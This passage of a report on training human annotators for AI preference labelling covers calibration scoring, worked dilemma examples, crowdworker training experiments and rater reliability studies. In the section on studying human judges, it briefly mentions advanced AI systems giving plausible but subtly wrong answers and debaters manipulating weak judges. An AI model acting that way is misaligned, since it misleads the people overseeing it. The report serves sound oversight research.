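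The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a person gave each possible outcome and what happened. An outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance also gives a 10% chance that it won't happen. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and answering 50% every time gives 0.5.

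In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to no training, training in imagining different scenarios, or training in probability. Each course took about 45 minutes. The probability course taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. It produced the most accurate forecasts, and in the second year it again improved accuracy over no training. Among first-year forecasters who worked alone, the average score midway through a question was 0.36 with probability training and 0.40 without, where lower is better.

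*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%, and that the benefit held up over four years. Trained forecasters who said they had compared an event with similar past cases tended to be more accurate, but they chose that method themselves, so it may not have caused their higher accuracy.

Training might have worked partly by making people return to the same question more often. A forum comment, *Is the one-hour training module publicly available?*, points out that in the third year trained forecasters made 4.27 forecasts per question, while untrained ones made 1.90. Mellers and colleagues had examined this possibility using data from the first two years, and found that training still helped after they controlled for the number and timing of forecasts.

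Annotators would probably gain less. The forecasters had at least a bachelor's degree, chose which questions to answer and often had months to revise their answers, whereas an annotator may have ten minutes. Still, the habit of comparing a case with similar ones transfers well to annotation. An annotator who sees the 94% figure can ask how often precise statistics without a source have proved correct when checked in the past.

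### Scoring annotators' confidence

A team can use the Brier score, where lower is better, to assess annotators' confidence on gold items with a factual answer. Annotators choose the more accurate response and say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%. Suppose one annotator labels ten items, claims 90% confidence every time and gets seven right. The average score is (7 × 0.02 + 3 × 1.62) / 10 = 0.50, the same as for someone who chooses 50% every time. With 70% confidence, the same labels would have scored (7 × 0.18 + 3 × 0.98) / 10 = 0.42.

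The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so people score best on average when they state their real confidence. Bonus schemes often lack this property. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, a correct judgement paid $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one paid $1 at 100% and $2 at 75%. An evaluator who was 70% sure could expect 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = $6.60 for claiming certainty but only 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = $3.40 for claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn readers not to treat the recorded confidence as true probabilities.

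A small sample gives little evidence of an annotator's calibration. A perfectly calibrated annotator who claims 80% confidence on each of 20 items will get between 13 and 19 right about 95% of the time. Scores from a short test can therefore be a reason to talk with an annotator, but they shouldn't decide who keeps the job. Calibration scores also require items with a correct answer. On the dementia pair, a score would only measure how well annotators estimate their chances of matching the designers' choice.

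It is uncertain whether such feedback makes annotators better calibrated. The most relevant warning is *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, in which Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. After the course, the analysts were less overconfident when giving a range for a number, such as a city's population, but even more underconfident when choosing between two options. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered analysts' confidence in general without teaching them to recognise when they were right.

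A preference label is also a choice between two options, so a lecture on overconfidence could harm annotators who are already too cautious. Other results are mixed. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023) followed 153 business students who forecast American football games, and found modest improvements from less than half an hour of training. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested two kinds of feedback and found that neither helped. A sensible trainer would first measure whether each annotator is overconfident or underconfident, and then correct only that.

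### The case for studying human judges

If developers teach AI systems human values by asking people questions, the result depends on how well people answer. People have biases and limited knowledge and time, and advanced systems may give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are hard to see. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that researchers should study people's ability to judge truth and confidence before AI systems come to depend on it.

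Irving and Askell focused on debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. They suspected that debate would help a good judge reach answers beyond their own knowledge but lead a poor one to reward the more skilful manipulation. They therefore asked how well people judge by default, whether tests can identify good judges, whether the skill transfers between subjects and whether training improves it. The forecasting tournament gave them some hope because its best performers, known as superforecasters, stayed ahead in later years. Irving and Askell wondered whether researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

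Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people took the place of AI debaters, using questions to which the experimenters knew the answer but the judge did not. False answers had to be plausible, and the judge had to be able to check some of the facts. The same conditions suit practice items for annotators, because a pair of responses with an obvious mistake teaches very little.

Since then, researchers have mostly changed what judges see. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe earlier results as mixed. Debate helped judges when the debaters had read a text that the judges could not see. When the debaters had no such advantage, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered on their own.

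Carro and colleagues' own experiments involved 507 decisions by people on little-known scientific topics. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before. When one copy argued for a single answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Reading opposing arguments evidently helps people more than reading an argument for one answer, but over 40% of the judgements were still wrong after a debate. They did not train the judges, so the 2019 question about training remains largely open.

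### When an item needs a specialist

Training cannot supply knowledge that an annotator lacks. Irving and Askell give the example of judging whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), one expert noticed an AI system had overlooked that two states in the expert's field were mutually exclusive. A careful outsider could have checked every name and date in that answer without noticing the error.

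Specialists sometimes disagree with each other. Cecil and Freedman had two medical experts review each of 114 sections, and the experts disagreed on 22 (19%). Pairs of professional fact-checkers disagreed on 66 of 203 (33%). These were mostly sections that someone had already questioned, so ordinary material would probably cause less disagreement. Still, a team should not assume that one specialist's label is correct, especially if it will become a gold item.

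The team can decide in advance where each kind of item should go:

| What decides the pair | Who should label it |
|---|---|
| A fact in a reliable public source | A trained annotator with web access and enough time |
| Whether a program works | Someone who can read the code and run a full set of tests |
| How to interpret evidence in a specialist field | Two specialists who work independently and record their sources |
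| A claim that nobody can check | Nobody, unless the task is to judge how well each response admits its uncertainty |

An AI model can also suggest passages to check, as GPT-5 did for Cecil and Freedman, but it missed about a quarter of the errors that the medical experts confirmed.

Sending items to specialists is expensive. If an ordinary label costs £1 and annotators pass 15% of pairs to a specialist who charges £5, the average cost rises from £1 to £1.75. A team with a fixed budget may do better to collect fewer labels on technical subjects than to let non-specialists guess, because annotators who guess will tend to favour whichever response sounds more certain.

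## Building and using worked dilemma examples

Trainers can use worked dilemmas to teach annotators to make judgements they can't look up, such as whether a comforting lie is better than a candid alternative. Each worked dilemma presents a hard case with the considerations on each side, the reasoning and the resulting label. These examples suit projects in which annotators apply the designers' judgement, but not surveys of annotators' own views.

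Cases can also settle questions that principles leave open. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes researchers who argue that people can agree on particular cases even when they would struggle to agree on broader principles. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes supplementing written principles with a collection of precedents built with subject experts, the public and language models.

### Why beginners learn from worked examples

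Beginners usually learn more from studying solved problems than from solving the same problems themselves, a finding known as the worked-example effect. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains it by the limits of working memory, which can handle only a little new information at once. Experts get round this limit because their long-term memory already groups the information into familiar patterns. Beginners have no such patterns, so they search for a solution more or less at random, which uses up the attention they need for learning.

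A new annotator looking at the dementia pair has to keep in mind two responses, several criteria, an order of priority and the father's likely reaction. A worked dilemma shows which of these to consider first and which one determines the label.

Most of the evidence for worked examples comes from subjects with right answers, such as mathematics. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations, a medium effect.

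Legal reasoning is a closer match for dilemmas. Nievelstein, van Gog and colleagues taught novice and advanced law students to reason about cases (*The worked example and expertise reversal effect in less structured tasks*, 2013). Some students received worked examples, some a description of the general steps to take, some both, and some no help. Students learned more from worked examples than from solving problems, even the advanced students, who knew significantly more about the subject beforehand.

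### When examples stop helping

Detailed guidance can hinder people who already know a task, because they have to reconcile each explanation with what they know. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. With more support, learners with little prior knowledge did better by about 0.51 standard deviations, while those with a lot did worse by about 0.43. The effect was weaker in languages and the humanities.

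It is unclear how soon annotators would outgrow worked examples. Nievelstein and colleagues found no reversal among their law students, and they reason that examples may stay useful for longer in loosely structured tasks because these take longer to master. In *Self explanation in the domain of statistics*, however, students who knew little learned most from reading worked arguments, while those who knew more learned most from writing their own. Preference labelling is probably more like law than statistics, but nobody appears to have tested this.

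Kalyuga also defines expertise narrowly, as fluency in one specific class of tasks. A dementia nurse who joins a labelling project may be an expert on how the father will react but a beginner at applying the company's priorities. The nurse can skip the medical background but still needs worked examples of the guidelines.

### Five ways to train web searchers

The most useful experiment on training paid online workers with examples is Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues' *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2016). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had to answer questions that took several web searches, and wrote down each step. The researchers assigned them in rotation to one of five groups:

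- The control group had no training.
- A second group solved two extra questions, without knowing that these were training.
- A third group solved the same two questions and then saw the correct answer and an expert's solution to each.
- A fourth group only read the two expert solutions, and could not move on for 30 seconds.
- A fifth group checked two solutions by other workers, answering questions about their quality.

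Everyone then faced the same five test questions.

| Training | Started | Answered a test question | Finished everything | Test accuracy | Average training pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 397 | 53% | 38% | 0.48 | $0 |
| Extra practice | 372 | 25% | 19% | 0.54 | $2.43 |
| Practice, then expert solution | 372 | 26% | 19% | 0.51 | $2.44 |
| Expert examples | 362 | 52% | 39% | 0.61 | $0.20 |
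| Checking peers' work | 369 | 44% | 29% | 0.55 | $1.00 |

Training with expert examples produced the highest accuracy and cost the least. Only expert examples and checking peers' work raised accuracy significantly above the control group's, and those two did not differ significantly in accuracy.

About three quarters of the workers in both practice groups left before answering a test question, which complicates the comparison. If the most motivated workers stayed, they would have raised the practice groups' scores, yet both groups still did worse than the workers who read examples. The example group lost only slightly more people than the control group, so dropout is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap between those two groups.

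Practice followed by an expert solution did surprisingly little good, even though it seems to combine two useful activities. Doroudi and colleagues suspect that workers used the solution only to find their own mistake. These workers were the least likely to make the common error of submitting an intermediate result as their final answer. But on the one question where that error was not a risk, they were right only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for untrained workers. Annotators may likewise check whether their label matches the trainer's and skip the reasoning.

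Workers rated the expert examples most useful for understanding the task (4.08 out of 5) and least useful for improving their search ability in general (3.25). This is encouraging for annotation under a shared standard, which mostly requires understanding what the designers want. But the workers were tested within the hour, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts.

### Using annotators' own work as examples

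Experts' time is expensive, so Doroudi and colleagues looked for peer solutions that could replace expert ones. Workers who had checked solutions with longer accounts of the search strategy did better afterwards, but whether those solutions had reached the right answer made no clear difference.

In a second experiment, one group checked a short peer solution and then a long one. Their test accuracy was 0.59, the same as that of a new group that read expert examples. Workers who checked randomly chosen solutions scored 0.57, which was not significantly different.

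According to the paper's abstract, filtered peer solutions can even be more effective than expert examples. This claim depends on 34 workers who scored 0.69. The researchers singled them out afterwards because they had checked a medium-length solution and then a long one. A new experiment would have to confirm the result before a team could rely on it. Choosing examples by length is also risky in preference labelling because trainees already tend to mistake length for quality.

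*Not Everyone Writes Good Examples but Good Examples Can Come from Anywhere* (Doroudi, Kamar and Brunskill, 2019) studied a task closer to preference labelling, in which workers compared pairs of similar products. Reading one or two randomly chosen examples by other workers did not significantly improve later comparisons. Sufficiently good examples did, though some of these helped more than others.

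A team can start from the written reasons it collected in its pilot, have a designer edit the best ones, and test the edited versions. If ten trainees who read a draft example do no better on new pairs than ten who did not, the team has reason to review the draft, though a comparison this small can detect only large effects.

### Letting past cases decide

Examples can also support annotators during paid work. In *DEXA*, Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to mark the phrases in medical reports that described a trial's participants, treatments and outcomes. Next to each sentence, software displayed three similar sentences that experts had already marked. The workers' average kappa with the experts was 0.68, compared with 0.40 for workers in an earlier project who had only general instructions and a few fixed examples. The two projects also used different interfaces and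 workers, so the examples may not account for the whole gain.

Similar dilemmas are harder to find than similar sentences. Software that compares wording might match the dementia pair with a question about care homes, even though the most relevant precedent is a case about deceiving someone for their own comfort.

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested a stricter use of past cases on questions that depend on a community's standards. Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments. Another 60 people, from two groups with different experiences of online abuse, rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5.

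Some participants worked from written rules. Others saw 15 past cases that software had selected as similar to the new one. They marked each case as a precedent if it was similar enough to support the same decision, and otherwise as not applicable. These precedents then determined the result, much as binding precedents do in court. Decisions counted as accurate if they matched either what the community's moderators had done or the group's average rating.

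| Group | Binding precedents compared with rules | Non-binding precedents compared with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Often see toxic posts, never targeted | +16.7 points | No significant difference |
| Often see toxic posts, have been targeted | +19.1 points | No significant difference |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 points | No significant difference |
| r/Games | +16.0 points | No significant difference |
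| r/AmItheAsshole | No significant difference | +20.0 points |

The non-binding figures come from the participants who reviewed past cases. After marking the precedents, they also gave their own decision, which did not have to follow those precedents. In four groups, these decisions were no more accurate than those of people who had only the rules. Participants were apparently better at recognising a similar case than at applying it, perhaps because they returned to their own opinion when deciding.

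The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask who was in the wrong in a personal conflict. Seeing past cases helped its members only when they were free to depart from those cases. Chen and Zhang suggest that the forum's tolerance of ambiguous posts may have reduced the advantage of precedents, but they don't have enough data to test this.

The experiment was small. The r/Coronavirus result comes from a single batch of ten comments, and at most one of the four gains would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for five comparisons. The past cases also came from the same source as the correct answers, so they contained information about the moderators' habits that the written rules lacked. This helps when annotators are supposed to reproduce the designers' judgement, but they would also reproduce the designers' mistakes.

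Annotators in training should therefore practise applying each example as well as read it. When a new pair resembles a worked dilemma, they can name the dilemma and follow its label unless they can point to a fact that makes the new pair different. If they find such a fact, they can send the pair to the designers, since there may be a gap in the guidelines.

### The dementia pair as a worked dilemma

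The example below is for an imaginary company whose annotators apply its designers' judgement. After its pilot, the company added a rule about lies that users plan to tell other people. Response A writes the daughter's line about the shops, and Response B declines but suggests another way to comfort her father.

| Part | What trainees read |
|---|---|
| Title | A user wants a white lie to comfort someone else |
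| Facts | The father has dementia and keeps asking for his wife, who died two years ago. The daughter asks for a specific lie. Neither response misleads her, and neither tells him about the death. The prompt does not say how he has reacted to similar lies. |
| For Response A | It does what she asked. It answers the question he keeps asking, which B avoids. |
| For Response B | It comforts him without deceiving him. It does not leave him waiting for someone who will never come home. |
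| Guideline | The chatbot may write a white lie for a user to tell someone else, unless the lie is likely to harm the listener or cost them money, property or a decision that is theirs to make. If the rule allows both responses, prefer the one that does more of what the user asked. |
| Purpose of the guideline | Users are responsible for what they say to their families. The exceptions protect people who cannot protect themselves. |
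| Label | Response A is slightly better. Nothing in the prompt suggests that the lie will harm him or cost him anything, so the rule allows both responses, and A does more of what she asked. |
| Strongest case against the label | Response B may calm him just as well, which would make the lie unnecessary. A man who expects his wife home may become anxious or go out to find her. An annotator who considers that likely should choose B under the same rule. |
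| Changed fact | The daughter adds that he got lost looking for his wife the last time someone told him she was at the shops. The lie is now likely to harm him, so Response B is much better. |

The title names the problem so that annotators can recognise it in pairs that have nothing to do with dementia. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) provides some support for this from a task in which crowdworkers labelled whether pictures contained a dog. Workers who read the names of difficult categories, such as "inanimate objects", labelled more accurately than those who saw example pictures. They also did better than workers who saw both, possibly because one picture can represent a category badly.

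The facts listed in a worked example include what the prompt leaves out, because trainees tend to fill gaps with their own experience. Someone whose grandfather wandered off at night may assume that the father in this example will too. If the list notes that the prompt does not mention the father's earlier reactions, the trainer can discuss that assumption separately from the rule.

A consideration belongs in the table only if it favours one response over the other. For example, the father would be upset to learn of his wife's death, but neither response tells him, so that point stays out.

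The strongest case against the label should persuade a reasonable person. It is best written by a designer who chose the other response, since someone who agrees with the label may write a weak objection. In this example, the objector accepts the rule but disputes a prediction about the father. This lets a trainee see that annotators who share a standard may still disagree about facts.

The changed fact tests whether trainees have understood the reasoning. Someone who has memorised "white lies to people with dementia are fine" will still choose Response A after reading that the father got lost. The trainer can also change something that should not affect the label, such as replacing the father with an aunt or making Response B twice as long.

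### A contrasting case

A second case should look like the first but have the opposite label. Suppose a son writes: "My dad has dementia and keeps asking what these papers are. Give me something to say so he thinks he's signing a birthday card. They put his house in my name." Response A offers "It's Auntie Jean's card, Dad. Just sign at the bottom." Response B declines and suggests asking a solicitor what he can do if his father can no longer manage his own affairs.

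Response B is much better. Both cases have a parent with dementia, a repeated question, an adult child and a gentle lie, but this lie would deprive the father of his house and of a decision that is his to make, so the rule's exception applies. The strongest objection is that the son may be carrying out a plan his father agreed to years ago. Even if he is, he has asked for help getting a signature from a man who doesn't know what he is signing.

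Trainees who see only these two cases might conclude that lies about property are wrong and lies about people are fine. A third case can prevent that by changing the setting and keeping the principle. A woman asks for a message that will make her husband think she is working late while she prepares his surprise party. Response A provides the message, and Response B advises her to be honest with him. The rule allows the lie, so Response A is better, even though the case involves no illness or grief.

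### Choosing the set

*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends illustrating labels with common cases, edge cases and, where labels seem to overlap, counter-cases. It adds that ambiguous labels need more examples than straightforward ones. A team with a limited number of examples should therefore use most of them to clarify the boundaries between labels.

Pradhan and colleagues tested this idea in their dog experiment. Examples nearly always improved accuracy, but ambiguous ones helped more than random ones. Workers also applied what they learned to similar cases. After reading that a robot dog did not count as a dog, they became better at rejecting stuffed toys. Examples helped less with wolves and foxes, because telling these from dogs takes knowledge that a few labelled cases can't supply. Each version of each task had only nine workers, who labelled ten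 pictures each, so the details are uncertain.

Annotators can help find hard cases. Pradhan and colleagues asked workers to search the web for pictures that would be difficult to label under the instructions. When workers could see what others had already found, 93% of their suggestions were valid examples of ambiguity, compared with 60% when they worked alone, though each figure comes from only 15 suggestions. One worker submitted a picture of a chihuahua labelled "toy dog", which taught the researchers that the term can mean a small breed as well as a plaything. Another submitted a photograph of a man, which the researchers took for spam until they realised he was the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

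For preference labelling, a trainer could give annotators the rule about white lies and ask each to invent a prompt that the rule does not clearly settle. The designers could then label the useful prompts and turn a few into worked dilemmas. They should keep these dilemmas separate from the test pairs, as Zlabinger and colleagues did with their expert labels, because otherwise a high score may only show that annotators remember the examples.

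### The order of teaching

Doroudi and colleagues tried one, two and three training tasks in a pilot. Some workers thought it unreasonable to read three expert examples before starting, so the researchers settled on two. Paid trainees will put up with more, but a team can still introduce a couple of dilemmas at a time and let annotators practise before reading more.

Early dilemmas should have one deciding consideration. Kalyuga describes experiments in which teachers first left out some of the connections between parts of a complex task and added them later. The house case is a better starting point than the original dementia pair because the father's loss outweighs everything else. Trainees can then move on to pairs in which kindness, candour and the user's request all matter.

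The trainer should also remove support gradually, a practice known as fading. *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving* recommends adjusting the pace to each learner's growing expertise. A worked dilemma can fade in four steps:

1. Trainees read the complete dilemma.
2. They receive a new pair with the facts, considerations and guideline, and supply the label and the strongest case against it.
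3. They receive a pair with only the guideline, and work out the facts and considerations themselves.
4. They receive a pair on its own and have to find the guideline.

A trainee who picks the right label for the wrong reason should stay on the same step. Someone who gets both the label and the reason right on several pairs can skip ahead, which also makes experienced annotators less likely to get bored.

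The evidence conflicts on whether trainees should explain each example to themselves. Barbieri and colleagues found that mathematics students benefited less from worked examples when teachers also prompted them to explain the examples to themselves. But the statistics students who already knew the subject gained most from writing their own arguments. Fading fits both findings reasonably well, because trainees read explanations as beginners and write their own as they advance.

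Trainers may also want to show mistakes. In *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025) found that examples containing errors had only a small advantage (0.136 standard deviations) over correct examples or problem-solving. Examples with errors worked better when the material explained the error or asked learners to explain it. In mathematics, Barbieri and colleagues found larger benefits from correct examples alone. One or two wrong answers, each with its error explained, are probably enough. A good choice is an answer in which the trainee rejects the comforting lie because the guidelines forbid misleading the user, but forgets that the user is the daughter.

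### How examples can teach the wrong lesson

**Surface features.** Trainees may learn a pattern that happens to match the labels. Zhao's *Worksheet*, written for a university course on annotation, contains five preference pairs on subjects such as picking a lock and comparing capitalism with socialism. Response B is the longer one in all five. The worksheet gives no answers and uses the pairs to start a discussion, so the pattern does little harm. But trainees could learn to prefer longer responses if a trainer turned the pairs into worked examples and chose B for most of them.

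A pattern like this can carry over into a model. Parmar and colleagues found that crowdworkers copied word patterns from their instructions. They also trained models on seven of the crowdworkers' datasets, using only items that contained the pattern. The smaller models averaged 55.9 on test items with the pattern and 42.2 on items without it. The gap was narrower for larger models, which averaged 54.5 and 50.0. These models answered questions and did not score preferences, but a reward model could learn a shortcut from its annotators in the same way.

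A team can check whether simple shortcuts solve its dilemmas. In a set of 12, someone who always picks the longer response should get about six right, and so should someone who always picks the first response, the more cautious one or the one that agrees with the user. If a shortcut gets ten right, the team needs to replace some of the dilemmas.

If one person writes all the dilemmas and agrees with the other designers on 85% of hard pairs, a set of 20 will contain about three labels that reflect only the writer's preference. The chance that it contains none is 0.85^20, or about 4%. Every trainee will learn those labels, so agreement between annotators will rise and hide the problem.

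At least two other designers should label each pair before they see the author's reasoning. If they disagree, they can change the label, clarify the guideline or present the case as contested. The finished example should separate what the guideline requires from what the author decided. In the dementia example, the guideline permits the lie, but the claim that the lie will probably do no harm is the author's judgement about one family.

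Having more annotators vote is not a reliable check. When Pradhan and colleagues gave workers randomly chosen examples for two of the less intuitive tasks, the majority of nine workers was wrong on more than half of the ambiguous pictures. The workers shared an interpretation that the researchers had not intended.

A worked dilemma ends with a label, which can make a close decision look certain. If five of seven designers chose Response A in the dementia pair, trainees should see that figure next to the label. They will then understand why "slightly better" is the right rating, and they are less likely to treat a colleague who chooses Response B as careless.

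Designers may also agree on a label for different reasons. Suppose one chose Response A because the daughter knows her father best, and another chose it because the lie seemed harmless. If the daughter then adds that her father got lost looking for his wife, only the second designer may switch to B. Designers should label this changed version separately before the example goes into the course. If they disagree, the trainer should present that version as an open question.

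## Practice, feedback and qualification tests

After reading the worked dilemmas, trainees can follow someone else's reasoning, but in paid work they must choose labels alone. They therefore next practise on pairs that the course designers have already labelled. Most research on this kind of practice comes from workplaces and hospitals, where psychologists have long trained managers and examiners to score other people's performance.

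### Teaching a standard or warning about mistakes

Frame-of-reference training gives raters a shared standard and makes them practise applying it. The psychologists Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 for people who assess employees. A session adapted for preference annotators would run like this:

1. The trainer explains each criterion and shows what strong, middling and weak responses look like.
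2. Trainees label several practice pairs alone and write a reason for each label.
3. The group compares labels and reasons.
4. The trainer reveals the label that the designers fixed in advance and explains it.
5. Trainees label new pairs, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose a practice pair has this prompt: "My mum has dementia and keeps trying to ring her bank. Give me something to say so she thinks it's shut." Response A provides a lie. Response B declines and suggests asking the bank how a relative can help with the account. A trainee who remembers the lie about the shops picks A. The trainer explains that this lie would stop the mother from making decisions about her own money, so the exception in the guideline applies and B is better.

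In rater error training, the trainer would instead describe common mistakes, such as halo (letting one good impression raise every score), leniency and overuse of the middle of the scale, and ask the same trainee to avoid them. The trainee might learn that a recent case can sway people, but not why the bank differs from the shops or which response is better.

Such warnings can backfire. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, cite evidence that rater error training reduces the errors it targets but may also make ratings less accurate. This is probably because raters overcorrect. A rater worried about the halo effect may take a response that is clear, accurate and kind and mark it down on one of those qualities. An annotator who has just heard about length bias may reject a long answer even though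 its extra paragraph contains what the user needs.

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues compared several training programmes with 85 psychology students and then with 42 employees. Groups who had learned about rater errors knew the most about biases. But raters on a combined course, which also taught the standard and included practice in careful observation, gave an employee's work the scores closest to the experts'. The combined course covered more material, and the students joined sessions that fitted their timetables, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the earlier finding that people can get better at recognising biases without getting better at avoiding them.

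### How much frame-of-reference training helps

In a 1994 meta-analysis of the early studies, Woehr and Huffcutt found that frame-of-reference training raised accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, pooled more than four times as many studies and, according to Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, found a gain of 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters on the first estimate and about 69% on the second. The later figure is safer for planning because it draws on far more evidence.

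In these studies, accuracy usually means how close a rater's scores are to experts' scores for the same performance. Roch and colleagues found that Borman's differential accuracy was among the kinds that improved most. It measures how well a rater's scores for different people rise and fall with the experts' scores. This is encouraging for preference labelling, where annotators need to know which of two responses is better, not exactly how good each one is. Still, the raters in these studies mostly judged people at work, and nobody has shown that accuracy would improve as much with chatbot responses.

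### Which part of the training works

Frame-of-reference training combines lessons, practice and feedback, so its average effect does not show which of these a team should pay for. A 2017 experiment, *Rater training*, separated these parts and compared them with a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice ratings made raters more accurate, and feedback on them increased the gain. Lessons on accurate rating raised agreement between raters but made them no more accurate than the control group.

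Agreement between annotators can rise while their accuracy stays the same. Suppose two annotators each match the designers' label on 70% of pairs and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. If a lesson then leads them to make the same mistakes, they will agree on every pair but still match the designers on only 70%.

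A lecture on the ethics of lying, or on why people favour long answers, could raise agreement by giving annotators a common way of thinking, and the team might take that rise as proof that the lecture had worked. Annotators still need to learn the guidelines before they can practise applying them. After that, another hour of practice with feedback is probably worth more than another hour of theory.

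Doroudi and colleagues found that web searchers learned more from reading expert solutions than from practising, which seems to conflict with this result. However, their workers practised on only two questions, while the raters in the 2017 experiment practised repeatedly. Web searchers also need a method, which an example can show them, whereas raters mostly need to learn how an expert would judge borderline cases. Reading a few worked dilemmas and then practising on many pairs is consistent with both experiments.

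### Trials with grant reviewers and clinical examiners

Even short training can teach people how to use a scale. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch an 11-minute video or no video. The video explained each point on the nine-point scale of the US National Institutes of Health, where 1 is best. It then described several proposals for viewers to score and gave the correct answers.

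Afterwards, the professors scored four one-sentence descriptions. For example, a description of a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness should get a 5. Those who had seen the video chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had not. Their reliability, a measure of how consistently different raters score the same items, was 0.89, compared with 0.61 for the other group. They also spent longer reading the funder's criteria (6.1 minutes versus 4.2).

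The 46 experienced reviewers were no more accurate than the novices, even though they had served on an average of 19 panels and said they knew the scale better. A team that hires experienced annotators should therefore still teach them what "slightly better" and "much better" mean on its own scale.

The test was easy because the descriptions came word for word from the official definitions and nobody had to read a real proposal. Sattler and colleagues call their results a best case. The video taught professors which number goes with "one moderate weakness", but deciding whether a weakness is moderate is harder.

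*Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy* (Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues, 2023) tested something closer to that harder skill in 36 physical therapists. The therapists watched videos of a student testing the strength of a patient's hip muscles and scored 15 parts of the student's performance from 0 to 2. One group received ordinary frame-of-reference training, in which they discussed the criteria and received feedback over two 90-minute online sessions. The control group studied only the scoring chart. The table shows how well each group's scores matched the correct ones, measured by kappa.

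| Group | Before | Afterwards | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Training, low scorers at the start | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Control, low scorers at the start | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Training, high scorers at the start | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Control, high scorers at the start | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The trained group scored higher than the control group at both later tests. But the control group had improved too, and the difference in improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Training produced a significantly larger improvement among the 25 therapists who started with a kappa below 0.6, but the other 11 gained nothing from it.

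The result after one month is weaker evidence than the result straight after training, which came from a test with new videos. Two of the three videos in the one-month test were ones that the trained group had watched again and discussed during the sessions, so these therapists may have remembered the answers.

A trial without a control group can show a much larger improvement. Frey-Vogel, Dzara and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, trained six doctors to score how well junior doctors taught a class. After a three-hour workshop, reliability rose from 0.04 to 0.64. At first the raters' scores had almost nothing in common, so any clear explanation of the form might have helped. Frey-Vogel and colleagues suggest testing raters who receive only the form and its guidebook, which would show whether the workshop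 was necessary.

The wider medical evidence looks discouraging at first. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) reviewed 14 studies of rater training for doctors who assess trainees. Four found a benefit and ten found no effect, including all four studies on technical skills such as tying surgical knots. One of these technical-skills studies tested rater error training with eight surgeons, and reliability was 0.71 with training and 0.80 without it.

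However, small trials often miss real effects. If training improves accuracy by 0.5 standard deviations, as the 2012 meta-analysis suggests, a trial with 20 raters in each group has only about a one-in-three chance of producing a statistically significant result. Out of 14 such trials, four or five would produce one, which is close to what the review found. The ten null results are therefore weak evidence against training, although the calculation does not prove that training worked in the real trials, which varied in size, method and outcome.

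Vergis and colleagues rated only one of the 14 studies as high quality. In that trial, doctors took a four-day course on assessing how trainees deal with patients, and their ratings were still more reliable eight months later. Few labelling projects could give everyone four days of training, and it is hard to tell from the review how much a shorter course would achieve.

### Annotation projects that train in rounds

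Many annotation teams use a simpler version of frame-of-reference training. Annotators label a batch, meet to discuss their disagreements, and then label another batch. Na, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses*, for a dataset about psychological defences, the often automatic ways people protect themselves from distress. Two annotators labelled ten conversations in each of four rounds. Their kappa was 0.50 in the first round, then 0.43, 0.64 and 0.67.

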